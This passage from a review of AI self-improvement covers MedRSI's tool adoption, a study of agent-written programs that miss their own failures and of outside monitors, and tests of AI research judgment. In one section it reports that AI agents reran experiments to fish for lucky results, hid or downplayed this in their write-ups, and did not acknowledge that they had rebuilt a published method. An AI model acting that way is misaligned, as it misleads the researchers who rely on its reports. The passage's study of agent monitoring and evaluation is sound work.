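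Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased cases the agent detects and the share of healthy cases it correctly identifies as healthy. Guessing gives about 50%. Clinical cost is the average harm score per patient, with correct diagnoses counting as zero.

In one example, a tool gains 1.2, 0.6 and 0.9 points in trials. The average gain is 0.9, so MedRSI adopts the tool if clinical cost has not risen. In another, a tool does very well on the discovery cases, but its results in later trials change by +3, −1 and −2 points. The average change is zero, so MedRSI rejects it. If the agent has gained another tool during the trials, MedRSI retests the candidate alongside that tool before adopting it.

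The cohorts are "later" only in the order of the experiment, because all the images came from existing collections. A tool's trials can also be short. MedRSI proposed the cup and disc model in round 3 and adopted it in round 4. No doctor approves a tool at any stage, although regulators would have a say in such changes in a hospital.

### Results on glaucoma and heart disease

Over 20 rounds, balanced accuracy on the test patients rose from 56.2% to 94.1% for glaucoma and from 56.5% to 82.3% for heart disease, averaged over five complete runs. The share of glaucoma cases detected rose from 28.4% with the original agent to 92.0% with the final one. But about a quarter of the final agent's positive glaucoma diagnoses were still wrong, because only 11.5% of the test photographs showed the disease.

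*MedAgent-Pro* (2025) describes a medical agent, also based on GPT-4o, that uses tools people designed for these diseases. The agent scored 90.4% on glaucoma and 77.8% on heart disease. MedRSI surpassed those scores after nine rounds on glaucoma and ten on heart disease.

MedRSI built 118 candidate tools in a typical run. Of these, 41 passed the discovery test and entered trials, and the agent adopted 16, eight for each disease. The largest gains came from the early segmentation and measurement tools. The cup and disc model added 7.6 points in its trials, and the ratio tool added 6.1. For heart disease, a model that outlines the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, added 5.8. A run took about four and a half days on one machine with specialised processors.

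The finished toolkit covered all five capability categories in MedAgent-Pro's toolkit, which MedRSI had not seen. The designers call this rediscovery. They also ran the system with three other foundation models, and all four models arrived at 11 of the 16 tool functions.

### Two tasks that MedAgent-Pro was not built for

In a second experiment, the designers gave MedRSI the complete MedAgent-Pro toolkit and set it two tasks that the toolkit's makers had not anticipated. The data came from private patient records.

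One task was to diagnose glaucoma from three examinations: a photograph, a scan of nerve-layer thickness, and a visual field test. MedAgent-Pro started at 79.2%. Most of the high-priority failures came from patients whose results seemed to conflict, such as someone with a normal-looking optic disc and early vision loss. MedRSI first built a separate reader for each new examination, which raised the score only to 81.6%. In round 4, it identified a different gap, that the agent interpreted the examinations one at a time, and proposed a single network that takes all three.

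This network gained 5.1, 6.8 and 5.6 points in its trials, an average of 5.8, and MedRSI adopted it. The final agent scored 92.1%, against 87.8% for a network the researchers built themselves with the same data and computing budget.

The other task was to estimate how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, using ultrasound images taken after an injection of a contrast agent. The agent reverses light and dark in the images, which caused errors in the existing tools. MedRSI trained a predictor on the only 120 contrast studies available, with modest success, and attributed the remaining errors to the shortage of data. It also had 2,716 ordinary studies labeled with the correct answers, so it trained a model to make them look like contrast studies and retrained the predictor on the real and synthetic images together.

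The average error in estimating the percentage of blood pumped fell from 7.9 to 5.1 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the researchers' own model. With synthetic images alone, the error was 7.3 points, so the real images were still necessary. The system identified a shortage of data, generated more, and used it to build a better tool, which goes further than anything the Darwin Gödel Machine proposed.

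### Removing the safeguards

The designers also ran MedRSI on glaucoma with one or more parts removed. These are the average scores on test patients:

| System | After 20 rounds | After 30 rounds | Tools after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MedRSI | 94.1% | 94.4% | 16 |
| All errors have equal priority | 88.7% | 88.3% | 15 |
| Adopt any tool that passes the discovery test | 82.4% | 76.9% | 42 |
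| Both of these changes | 77.4% | 72.7% | 45 |
| One trial cohort instead of three | 90.6% | 84.7% | 31 |
| No grouping of failures | 90.2% | 90.1% | 14 |
| No training of new models | 84.3% | 84.0% | 11 |

With equal priorities, the agent scored higher than the full system on its training cases (97.8% against 95.7%) but lower on new patients. It spent 63% of its early effort on borderline eyes, where a wrong answer does little harm, and built tools to make fine distinctions among them. The full system spent most of its effort on serious errors, such as missed advanced disease, and built the rim measurement tool in response. As a result, it did slightly worse on the borderline eyes.

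Immediate adoption did better at first. After eight rounds the agent had 22 tools and scored 89.6%, compared with nine tools and 88.6% for the full system. After that, the agent got steadily worse. One of its tools, which scored the texture of the rim, had gained 6.1 points on the discovery cases, but it had learned quirks of particular cameras and lighting. The agent then used it in 81% of glaucoma cases. Within four rounds MedRSI had built three more tools to process the misleading score, and a growing share of failures came from that score.

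The full system rejected the same tool. The tool's three published cohort results of −2.3, −5.4 and −3.1 points average −3.6, but the text gives −1.2. The tool fails the rule with either figure.

Research on other agents supports testing a change on more than the failures that prompted it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 383 agent-written rules that a replay test had rejected, and found that 211 of them helped with the failure they were meant to fix but damaged something that had worked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites a benchmark on which agents with self-written skills scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents with none.

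The evidence on stricter adoption rules is less consistent. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, had small language models revise their own instructions when no real improvement was available. Keeping every change that raised the score led to 13 to 21 adopted changes per run. At least 72% of them were useless or harmful, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. A strict statistical test prevented nearly all of this. But Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found no such decline in their preregistered runs, and none of the stricter rules they tried beat simple acceptance over a whole run.

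The two results may differ from MedRSI's because the systems change different things. When a model rewrites a single instruction, the new version replaces the old one, so a later rewrite can remove a mistake. MedRSI adds tools, and later tools depend on earlier ones, so adopting a bad tool is probably harder to undo and waiting before adoption is more useful.

### What people supplied

MedRSI chose its own targets and remedies within a structure fixed by people, who chose the foundation model and wrote the workflow, the harm rubric and the adoption rule. People also supplied the outlines used to train the cup and disc model. They provided the correct diagnosis for every training case, so the agent never had to notice a mistake by itself.

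People also provided a menu of network designs, including a three-branch network for combining different inputs, a network for translating one kind of image into another, and U-Net. MedRSI based its solutions to the two unanticipated tasks on the first two designs. MedAgent-Pro's designers may not have foreseen those tasks, but MedRSI's designers had given it suitable components. The system still had to work out when to use them, and it did diagnose the shortage of contrast images. But its designers' claim that it "invents new clinical AI models" gives it too much credit.

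MedRSI may not have rediscovered the cup-to-disc ratio from its failures, because doctors have long used it to assess glaucoma and a model trained on medical text would know this. Agreement among four foundation models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they shared the same menu, labels and textbooks. No published ablation tests the proposer on unrelated failures, as Rong He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine in effect did, so almost any set of glaucoma errors might have led to a cup measurement. Grouping the failures does seem to help, since without it the system built four near-duplicate tools for the same gap.

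MedRSI's proposer also stays the same throughout. In *MedicalRSI*, a separate project, Wang, Palangi and colleagues (2026) call improvement recursive only if the method of improving changes too. They trained one small model both to carry out tasks in patient records and to write guidance for itself from its failures. The share of guidance that made the model perform worse than having none fell from 29% in the first five rounds to 16% in the last five. By their definition, MedRSI's self-improvement is not recursive, even though its toolkit improves.

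### How many tools were lucky

Three cohorts may be too few to distinguish useful tools from those that score well by chance, though they are better than one. If a tool has no effect, and chance makes its measured gain vary between cohorts with a standard deviation of 3 points, its average gain over three cohorts has a standard deviation of 3/√3, or about 1.7 points. About 39% of such tools would then clear the 0.5-point margin. The requirement on clinical cost would reject some of them, but a lucky run of correct diagnoses usually lowers that cost too.

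This is an illustration, because the designers did not report how much chance affected each cohort, but its assumption is not extreme. MedRSI had 200 glaucoma photographs for trials, or about 67 per cohort. If glaucoma was as common there as in the test set, about eight of the 67 showed the disease, and changing the diagnosis for one of those eight would move balanced accuracy by about 6 points. For heart disease, the trial data came from only 19 people.

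MedRSI adopted 16 of the 41 tools it tested, which is also 39%. The match is a coincidence, since the 3 points were an assumption, but it means the rejection rate alone is no evidence that the rule was selecting good tools. The size of the gains is more informative. In the illustration, half of the useless tools that passed would show gains below 1.5 points, and a gain of 7.6 would be extremely rare. The cup and disc model and the ratio tool almost certainly helped. Seven of the 16 adopted tools gained less than 2 points, and luck could explain any one of those gains.

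Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, prove that if the margin is larger than the error in the measured gain, then with high probability every adopted change is a real improvement on average. In MedRSI, a margin of 0.5 points is probably far smaller than that error. They also show that a system can safely reuse test cases for many decisions if the proposer learns only whether each change passed. MedRSI tested about 22 glaucoma tools on 200 photographs, so it must have reused patients across tools, and the detailed results of rejected tools could inform later proposals.

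Relying on averages carries a further risk. MedRSI compares each tool with the current agent, so small losses for one group of patients could build up over many adoptions while the overall score rises. Hamm and Zhang saw losses of this kind in 13 of 30 runs in which a language model edited its own prompt, but in none of 30 runs that checked every category of task against its starting score or its best score so far.

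The locked test set partly addresses the concern about luck. The designers computed test results only after freezing every version of the agent, so a tool that had just been lucky in its trials would have had no advantage on the test, and lucky adoptions cannot explain the 38-point rise on glaucoma. But the test measures the toolkit as a whole, so some of the 16 tools could be useless without lowering the score much.

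The test sets are also small. The glaucoma set has 200 photographs, about 23 of which show the disease, so getting one of those 23 wrong lowers balanced accuracy by about 2 points. MedRSI's 3.7-point lead over MedAgent-Pro is therefore equivalent to classifying about two more diseased eyes correctly. The reported 95% confidence interval for the final score is 92.8% to 95.4%, but with so few diseased eyes, ordinary sampling error would be about 6 points in either direction. Repeating the run five times evens out the agent's randomness but doesn't add any patients. The heart disease test has 19 people, about seven of them ill, which is too few to show that MedRSI beat the human-designed agent.

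The three-examination glaucoma task gives firmer evidence, because its test set has 486 eyes from 312 patients, 38% of them with the disease. The joint network also gained more than 5 points in every trial cohort, each of which had 130 eyes. All of those patients came from the two eye centres that supplied the training data, so the result does not show how the network would perform at a hospital with different equipment.

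## Programs that do not notice their own failures

A system without correct answers like those MedRSI received can plan only around the limitations it notices. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether the programs that AI agents write report their own failures, and whether the agents could have repaired the unreported ones.

### A program that runs without its author

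Each agent in this study writes a program for the task, runs it, studies the records and revises the code over many rounds. The finished program then does the task without the agent. It is fast because it doesn't call a language model before each action, but that also means no model checks whether something has gone wrong.

The program can get help only through its runtime checks, which the agent writes as code along with the program. At each step, a check tests one assumption and returns a verdict of confirmed or contradicted, or no verdict if the assumption does not apply. In most tasks, the program raises an alarm once a check has at least three contradictions and more contradictions than confirmations. The alarm calls the agent back. The agents were instructed to write a check for every condition that the program's rules relied on. However, only the task score decided which version of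 a program survived, regardless of how good its checks were.

Cao and colleagues froze the finished programs and changed their environments in ways that left the tasks possible. In Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers, one change swapped the up and down controls. In a simulated online service, another made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. Separate AI sessions wrote most of the changes without seeing the programs. Three definitions applied throughout:

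- A failure is a program that keeps less than half of its original average score over ten runs in the changed environment.
- A miss is a failure in which the checks raise an alarm in fewer than half of those runs.
- A repair is a revision by the same agent, in one session and with no hint about the change, that brings the score back to at least half of the original.

A program that used to average 3.6 rescues per game therefore fails if its average drops below 1.8. If its checks raise an alarm in only four of the ten games, the failure counts as undetected.

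### Failures without an alarm

Most of the results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its programs scored high on all five tasks, but on four of them the programs' own checks missed at least half of the failures.

| Task | What the program does | Failures | Missed by its own checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Rescues divers in an arcade game | 168 | 52% |
| Kangaroo | Climbs through the levels of an arcade game | 22 | 55% |
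| Service scaling | Adds and removes servers as traffic changes | 25 | 64% |
| AppWorld | Compiles a daily report from several apps | 28 | 89% |
| Craftax | Survives in an open-ended game | 8 | 0% |

The results from the smaller samples are imprecise. The 95% interval for Kangaroo runs from 13% to 91%, and the eight Craftax failures come from only three programs. The AppWorld result is more reliable than a sample of 28 failures would normally be. Cao and colleagues chose the definition of failure for AppWorld only after two earlier ones had produced too few cases, but they then preregistered it and tested 16 new programs. The checks in those programs missed 95% of 112 failures.

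A more sensitive alarm would not have solved the problem. In Seaquest, the checks already raised an alarm in 21% of games where nothing had changed, because normal play also contradicts many of the assumptions.

On three of the tasks, the researchers also called the agent back after every failure, with or without an alarm. Codex repaired 69 of the 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in service scaling and all 55 in AppWorld. More than half of these came from programs written in formats that had no checks, so the totals overstate how many failures the checks missed. Among Codex's programs with checks, the share of failures that the programs missed and Codex then repaired was 48% in Seaquest, 64% in service scaling and 89% in AppWorld.

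Codex did equally well in Seaquest after failures that had raised an alarm, repairing 27 of 30. But the repairs were narrow, and repaired AppWorld programs handled the other changes no better than before. Two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, could rarely repair their service-scaling programs, so noticing more failures would have helped them little.

### A correct check that never applied

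One program for playing the game Seaquest had a rule for chasing divers and a check that reaching a diver adds one to the number of divers aboard. The researchers then made nearby divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine kept chasing them but never reached one, so the check never produced a result. Steering, firing and oxygen worked as before, and the other checks passed. Rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero, and the program raised no alarm in any of the ten games.

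The check itself was correct, but the program also depended on the assumption that chasing a diver leads to reaching it, which the agent had neither stated nor tested. The problem was clear in the records by step 1,500 of the first game, because the number of divers aboard had stopped changing at its normal rate.

Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by leaving the programs unchanged and adding "relations" to their checks. Each relation is a statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers changes. Adding relations that were informative about the change cut misses from 52% to 4% in Seaquest, from 65% to 4% in service scaling (across all seven models tested) and from 48% to 20% in Kangaroo. Adding the same number of irrelevant relations made almost no difference.

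Choosing the informative relations required knowing what had changed, which an agent would not know. But 32 relations picked at random did about as well, leaving 4%, 4% and 15% of failures undetected. The researchers supplied the list to pick from and 20 normal runs for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the records contained evidence of the failures, but not whether an agent would have looked for it.

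### Monitors from outside the program

An outside monitor can check the same records without relying on the program's own assumptions. The simplest one that Cao and colleagues tried raises an alarm when a program's successes fall below half their usual number. It missed 7% of failures in Seaquest, 9% in Kangaroo and 8% in service scaling, and raised alarms in at most 5% of unchanged runs. Its accuracy is unsurprising because the rule almost restates their definition of failure. The agents' checks did much worse than this one-line rule, which is more surprising. The rule also needs a visible score, and an AppWorld program gets no signal of whether its report is correct.

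A more general monitor learned the normal range of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs. It missed 5%, 18% and 0% of failures on the same three tasks and rarely raised an alarm when nothing had changed. However, it also raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. It missed 61% of failures in AppWorld, and in Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of normal days.

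Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, found similar limits with monitors trained only on healthy runs. A monitor calibrated on one language model and then used on another raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs, though it worked well after recalibration. The monitor caught every case with corrupted inputs, while a language model acting as judge caught only 18% of them. The judge did catch every case in which an agent had drifted from its goal. Dubey also tested a check that recomputed an agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54%, with a false-alarm rate of 17%.

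### Telling the agent what its checks are for

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to the agent's instructions, explaining that the program would run alone in a changing environment, that only a failed check could call the agent back, and that without an alarm the program would keep failing. With this paragraph, the share of failures that new Codex programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The researchers had predicted in writing that the checks would still miss at least 30% of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld.

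All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, which none of the ordinary programs did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so the agent's other checks were no better than before. In AppWorld, Codex added checks that compared the results of independent ways of getting the same information, such as requesting a filtered list and filtering the full list afterwards. False alarms rose from 6% to 10% of unchanged games in Seaquest and stayed at zero on unchanged AppWorld days.

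The paragraph explained a purpose and also told the agent to write checks that would fail whenever the program could no longer achieve its goal. The original instructions had asked about the conditions behind each rule, and Codex wrote checks on those conditions. Much of Codex's apparent blindness may therefore have come from following a narrow request literally.

This explanation does not apply to the three open models that received the same paragraph in AppWorld, whose checks still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures. When the researchers sought broader coverage by telling Codex to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8% of unchanged Seaquest games.

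### Why a better repairer hardly helped

A repairer can act only after something triggers it. Suppose a program works perfectly for three days, then the environment changes and it produces nothing from day 4 onward. Without an alarm, it delivers 30% of its normal value over ten days, however good the repairer is. If an alarm on day 4 leads to a full repair, the program loses only that day and delivers 90%.

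Cao and colleagues pieced together ten-day runs of this kind from their recorded results, allowing one repair session per run. These are the values for programs with checks that failed after the change:

| What calls the agent | Seaquest | Service scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

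Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, while keeping the program's own checks, would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service scaling. In 22 of the 61 Seaquest runs, the checks never called Codex. In another 24, a false alarm used up the only session before the change, so a perfect repairer could have helped only in the remaining 15. The limit of one session therefore exaggerates the loss from relying on the checks. If early false alarms don't count toward that limit, the general monitor's lead over the checks in Seaquest shrinks from 0.35 to 0.21, which is still large.

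### Noticing as a separate ability

Codex could recognise these failures when someone gave it the records. Given unlabelled recordings of its Seaquest programs, it identified a change in all 120 failing games and in none of the 80 unchanged ones. But the programs it had written did not collect or use the evidence needed to notice the failures.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language models of the time struggled to locate errors in reasoning but could correct them when given the location. Current coding agents have a related weakness. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests from detailed descriptions of 165 applications. The best agent's tests caught 55.5% of the planted faults, although the programs it built from the same descriptions passed 91.8% of the reference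 tests.

An agent can also overlook a problem while the model is still choosing every action. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, disrupted the tools of six models. The agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool returned an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems 26.8% of the time when the tool had worked. Models with extra reasoning noticed fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts, changed their plans more often, and recovered about as often. A line in the prompt asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference, though it was much vaguer than the paragraph that helped Codex.

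Agents tend to be too confident when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed proposed software repairs and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the repairs worked. Asking the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence but did not remove it.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them unaided. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error but carried on with the task and got past it. A fixed program is much less able to recover unaided because it cannot work out a new approach when its rules stop working.

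### What this means for a roadmap

Cao and colleagues studied repairs to individual programs and did not ask agents to plan new capabilities. Still, a self-generated roadmap starts from the failures in a system's records, so it will leave out limitations that never appear there. The expense agent found its exchange-rate problem because the accounts department sent claims back. If the department had paid the wrong amounts without comment, the agent might have spent the month on two-page receipts instead. Its proposal would have been sensible, and a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that it omitted a more serious problem.

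The result applies only partly to systems whose failures are scored for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, does not need to notice that it has failed a task, because the benchmark records the failure. The miss rates from Seaquest or AppWorld are therefore of little use for predicting how such a system performs during development, although it can still overlook weaknesses in abilities that the benchmark does not test. The result applies more closely once the system is in use and no longer receives scores. A diagnostic agent that does not find out which of its diagnoses were wrong is in much the same position as an AppWorld program that cannot tell whether its report is correct.

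A program that receives a failing score also has to work out what went wrong. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, records of agents' failed attempts at games, shopping and travel planning. The models correctly judged whether something had gone wrong about 94% of the time, but this was fairly easy because the researchers had chosen records that contained failures. Both models correctly located and explained the failure in fewer than 30% of the records. When Qwen3-32B had fully understood an earlier mistake in carrying out a step, agents built on it avoided a similar mistake 48.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% when it had not.

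A system whose work is scored can also fail to predict the harm its changes will do. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that edits a coding agent's scaffold and predicts which of 89 tasks each edit will fix or break. It predicted 51.4% of the tasks that its edits fixed, about five times the rate expected by chance, but only 11.1% of the tasks that they broke, about twice the rate expected by chance. The system can respond to broken tasks once the next round of scoring reveals them, but that scoring would not detect damage to abilities that the 89 tasks do not test.

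## AI agents choosing research directions

Most of the remedies that systems have proposed for their own limitations already existed in some form. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave itself a better file editor, and MedRSI trained a standard network to outline the optic cup. Other limitations have no known remedy. For example, the expense agent might keep failing on receipts too faded for any existing method to read. It could propose a tool to read them, but building the tool would take research, and the agent would have to decide what to try.

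In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call this kind of judgment "research taste", which includes picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An agent can do one of these well and another badly, which explains much of the apparent disagreement among four tests from 2026.

### Choosing experiments for a set problem

TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments after people have chosen the problem. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data, training a language model from scratch and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot learn the answers.

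The model under test describes an experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The model then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. Because the same agent writes the code for every model tested, differences in the models' own coding skill should have little effect on the result.

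The human participants were 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline. If that attempt took 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

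The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beat this standard, though by an uncertain amount. There were about three people per task, and a larger group might well have included someone better. The measure is also of speed, and in a direct comparison a model gets no extra credit for exceeding the best human score. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the results into human terms. The efficiency of leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

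Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback and easily checked results. A model that tries a bad idea on such a task soon gets a bad score.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked two AI agents to invent a technique for improving an already trained language model, rather than to get a better score on a narrow task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a language model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

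Sol's method achieved 35% of the paper's gain under a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from a practice that Epoch AI did not accept. Without that practice, and at similar training times, the method achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. The transcripts show that both models knew this would make their results look better than they were. Fable 5 noted that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

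This is objective hacking, and it would be particularly damaging in a self-generated roadmap, because each proposal builds on the system's conclusions from earlier experiments. An agent that records a lucky run as a discovery may spend the next month building on it. In TasteVal, by contrast, an audit found no cheating in the official submissions of the current leading models. The models never saw their scores on the final test data, and separate monitors reviewed each experiment.

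Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not match the paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging that it had done so. Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild the method but stopped after several disappointing experiments.

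The test is demanding in that its standard is a single published success, and many capable researchers with the same budget might also fail to invent something as good.

### Two unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was prepared for. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

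Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented GPUs and access to the open web. The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem, though a person had to repair one bug in the scaffold. Even so, the personas paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, so their main problem was not a lack of plausible ideas. They tested their ideas one at a time, starting with the most ambitious, on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped each one when the result was weak. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data and concluded that no such signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The other agent set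 aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

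Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, nearly all of the same failures appeared. Twelve collaborators also made predictions beforehand, which are a useful check on hindsight. Their median estimate of the agents' chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. Nine of the eleven who predicted how the engineering would go expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents did not.

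### Staying with the first plan

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train other models and distinguishes an agent's strategy from its execution. The strategy is the choice of training algorithm, data source and training stages. Execution is everything the agent does within that choice, such as adjusting settings, reformatting data and fixing bugs.

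Suppose the best possible strategy would score 90, the agent's first strategy could score at most 70, and the agent has reached 65. Better execution of the first strategy can gain at most 5 more points, however much computing power the agent uses. To gain the other 20, it has to change its strategy.

In 1,338 recorded attempts, agents generally improved the models they were training. But they changed strategy between consecutive training runs only 74 times out of 3,557 (2.1%). The starting strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. OpenAI's Codex usually chose a method that uses less compute by adjusting only a small share of a model's parameters, while Anthropic's Claude Code usually retrained all of them.

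On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, even the agent that switched plans most often did so in only about 11% of steps. Switching rarely is fine if the first plan is good, but these plans were clearly not good, because final scores stayed close to zero.

Lim and colleagues then tried to find out what would make an agent reconsider. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that diagnosed its results. With this help, Claude's execution improved considerably, and it closed 75.1% of the gap between the raw model and its developer's finished version, up from 48.6%. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. At one point it noted in its journal that the current method had stopped producing gains, and it wrote the code for a different one but never ran it.

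When a person reviewed the plan before training began, the agent adopted the new plan and then clung to it. Telling the agent mid-run to switch to a specific alternative was more effective. The agent then beat its own recorded continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 points. When only asked to reconsider, without a named alternative, the agent reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

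The human advantage comes partly from the study's design. Lim and colleagues chose both when to switch and what to switch to, and used one run per benchmark, so they showed that a better route existed but not that switching usually helps. They also used an older model, because newer ones gave erratic results or trained on the test questions.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem to have had the opposite fault of giving up promising ideas too soon. In both cases, the agent had to decide whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was wrong, the test was too small, or the settings needed work. One plausible explanation is that the agents chose whichever interpretation made it easiest to continue, since a training agent can always adjust another setting and an agent writing a paper can always make a more modest claim.

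This also makes the TasteVal result less surprising. If every experiment returns a reliable score within hours, an agent can choose good experiments and rarely has to decide whether the whole approach has failed. Opus 5.5 is much newer than Opus 4.6, so part of the difference may come from general improvements in the models.

### Choosing the question

People chose the problem in all four tests. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent formed its own questions from written instructions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and scored them low on novelty and generality. No one had checked those reviewers against human decisions. The kind of research also changed with the one or two sentences that set the area, so whoever wrote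 them still influenced the direction a good deal.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new evaluations of AI in a related task from its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system that planned its own capabilities would need good evaluations to find out whether it had gained them. People supplied the evaluations for every system described so far, apart from the internal checks that Organon and a few others write for themselves.

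Research ideas are also hard to judge before anyone has tried them. Researchers at Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers choosing the better proposal in each pair. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choices are preferences about proposals, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right.

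### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure who decided what the code was for. Anthropic says its engineers now direct and review code that they used to write themselves.

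In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what the figure implies for research, though not all his colleagues agree with him. If an engineer used to spend half her time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires that work, then even instant coding could only double her output. An eightfold rise means either that AI also speeds up the other work or that people now write more code for each useful result, for instance to test ideas they would once have skipped.

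Anthropic also gave Claude-based agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for roughly $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Like TasteVal, this is good evidence that agents can run a search when someone has given them a clear score.

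Another Anthropic test comes closer to choosing a direction. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from five months earlier. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the result cannot show that the model has better judgment than researchers in general. The test also gave the model someone else's decision to review at a point where a change was due, whereas the agent that Lim and colleagues studied failed to question its own plan when it needed to.

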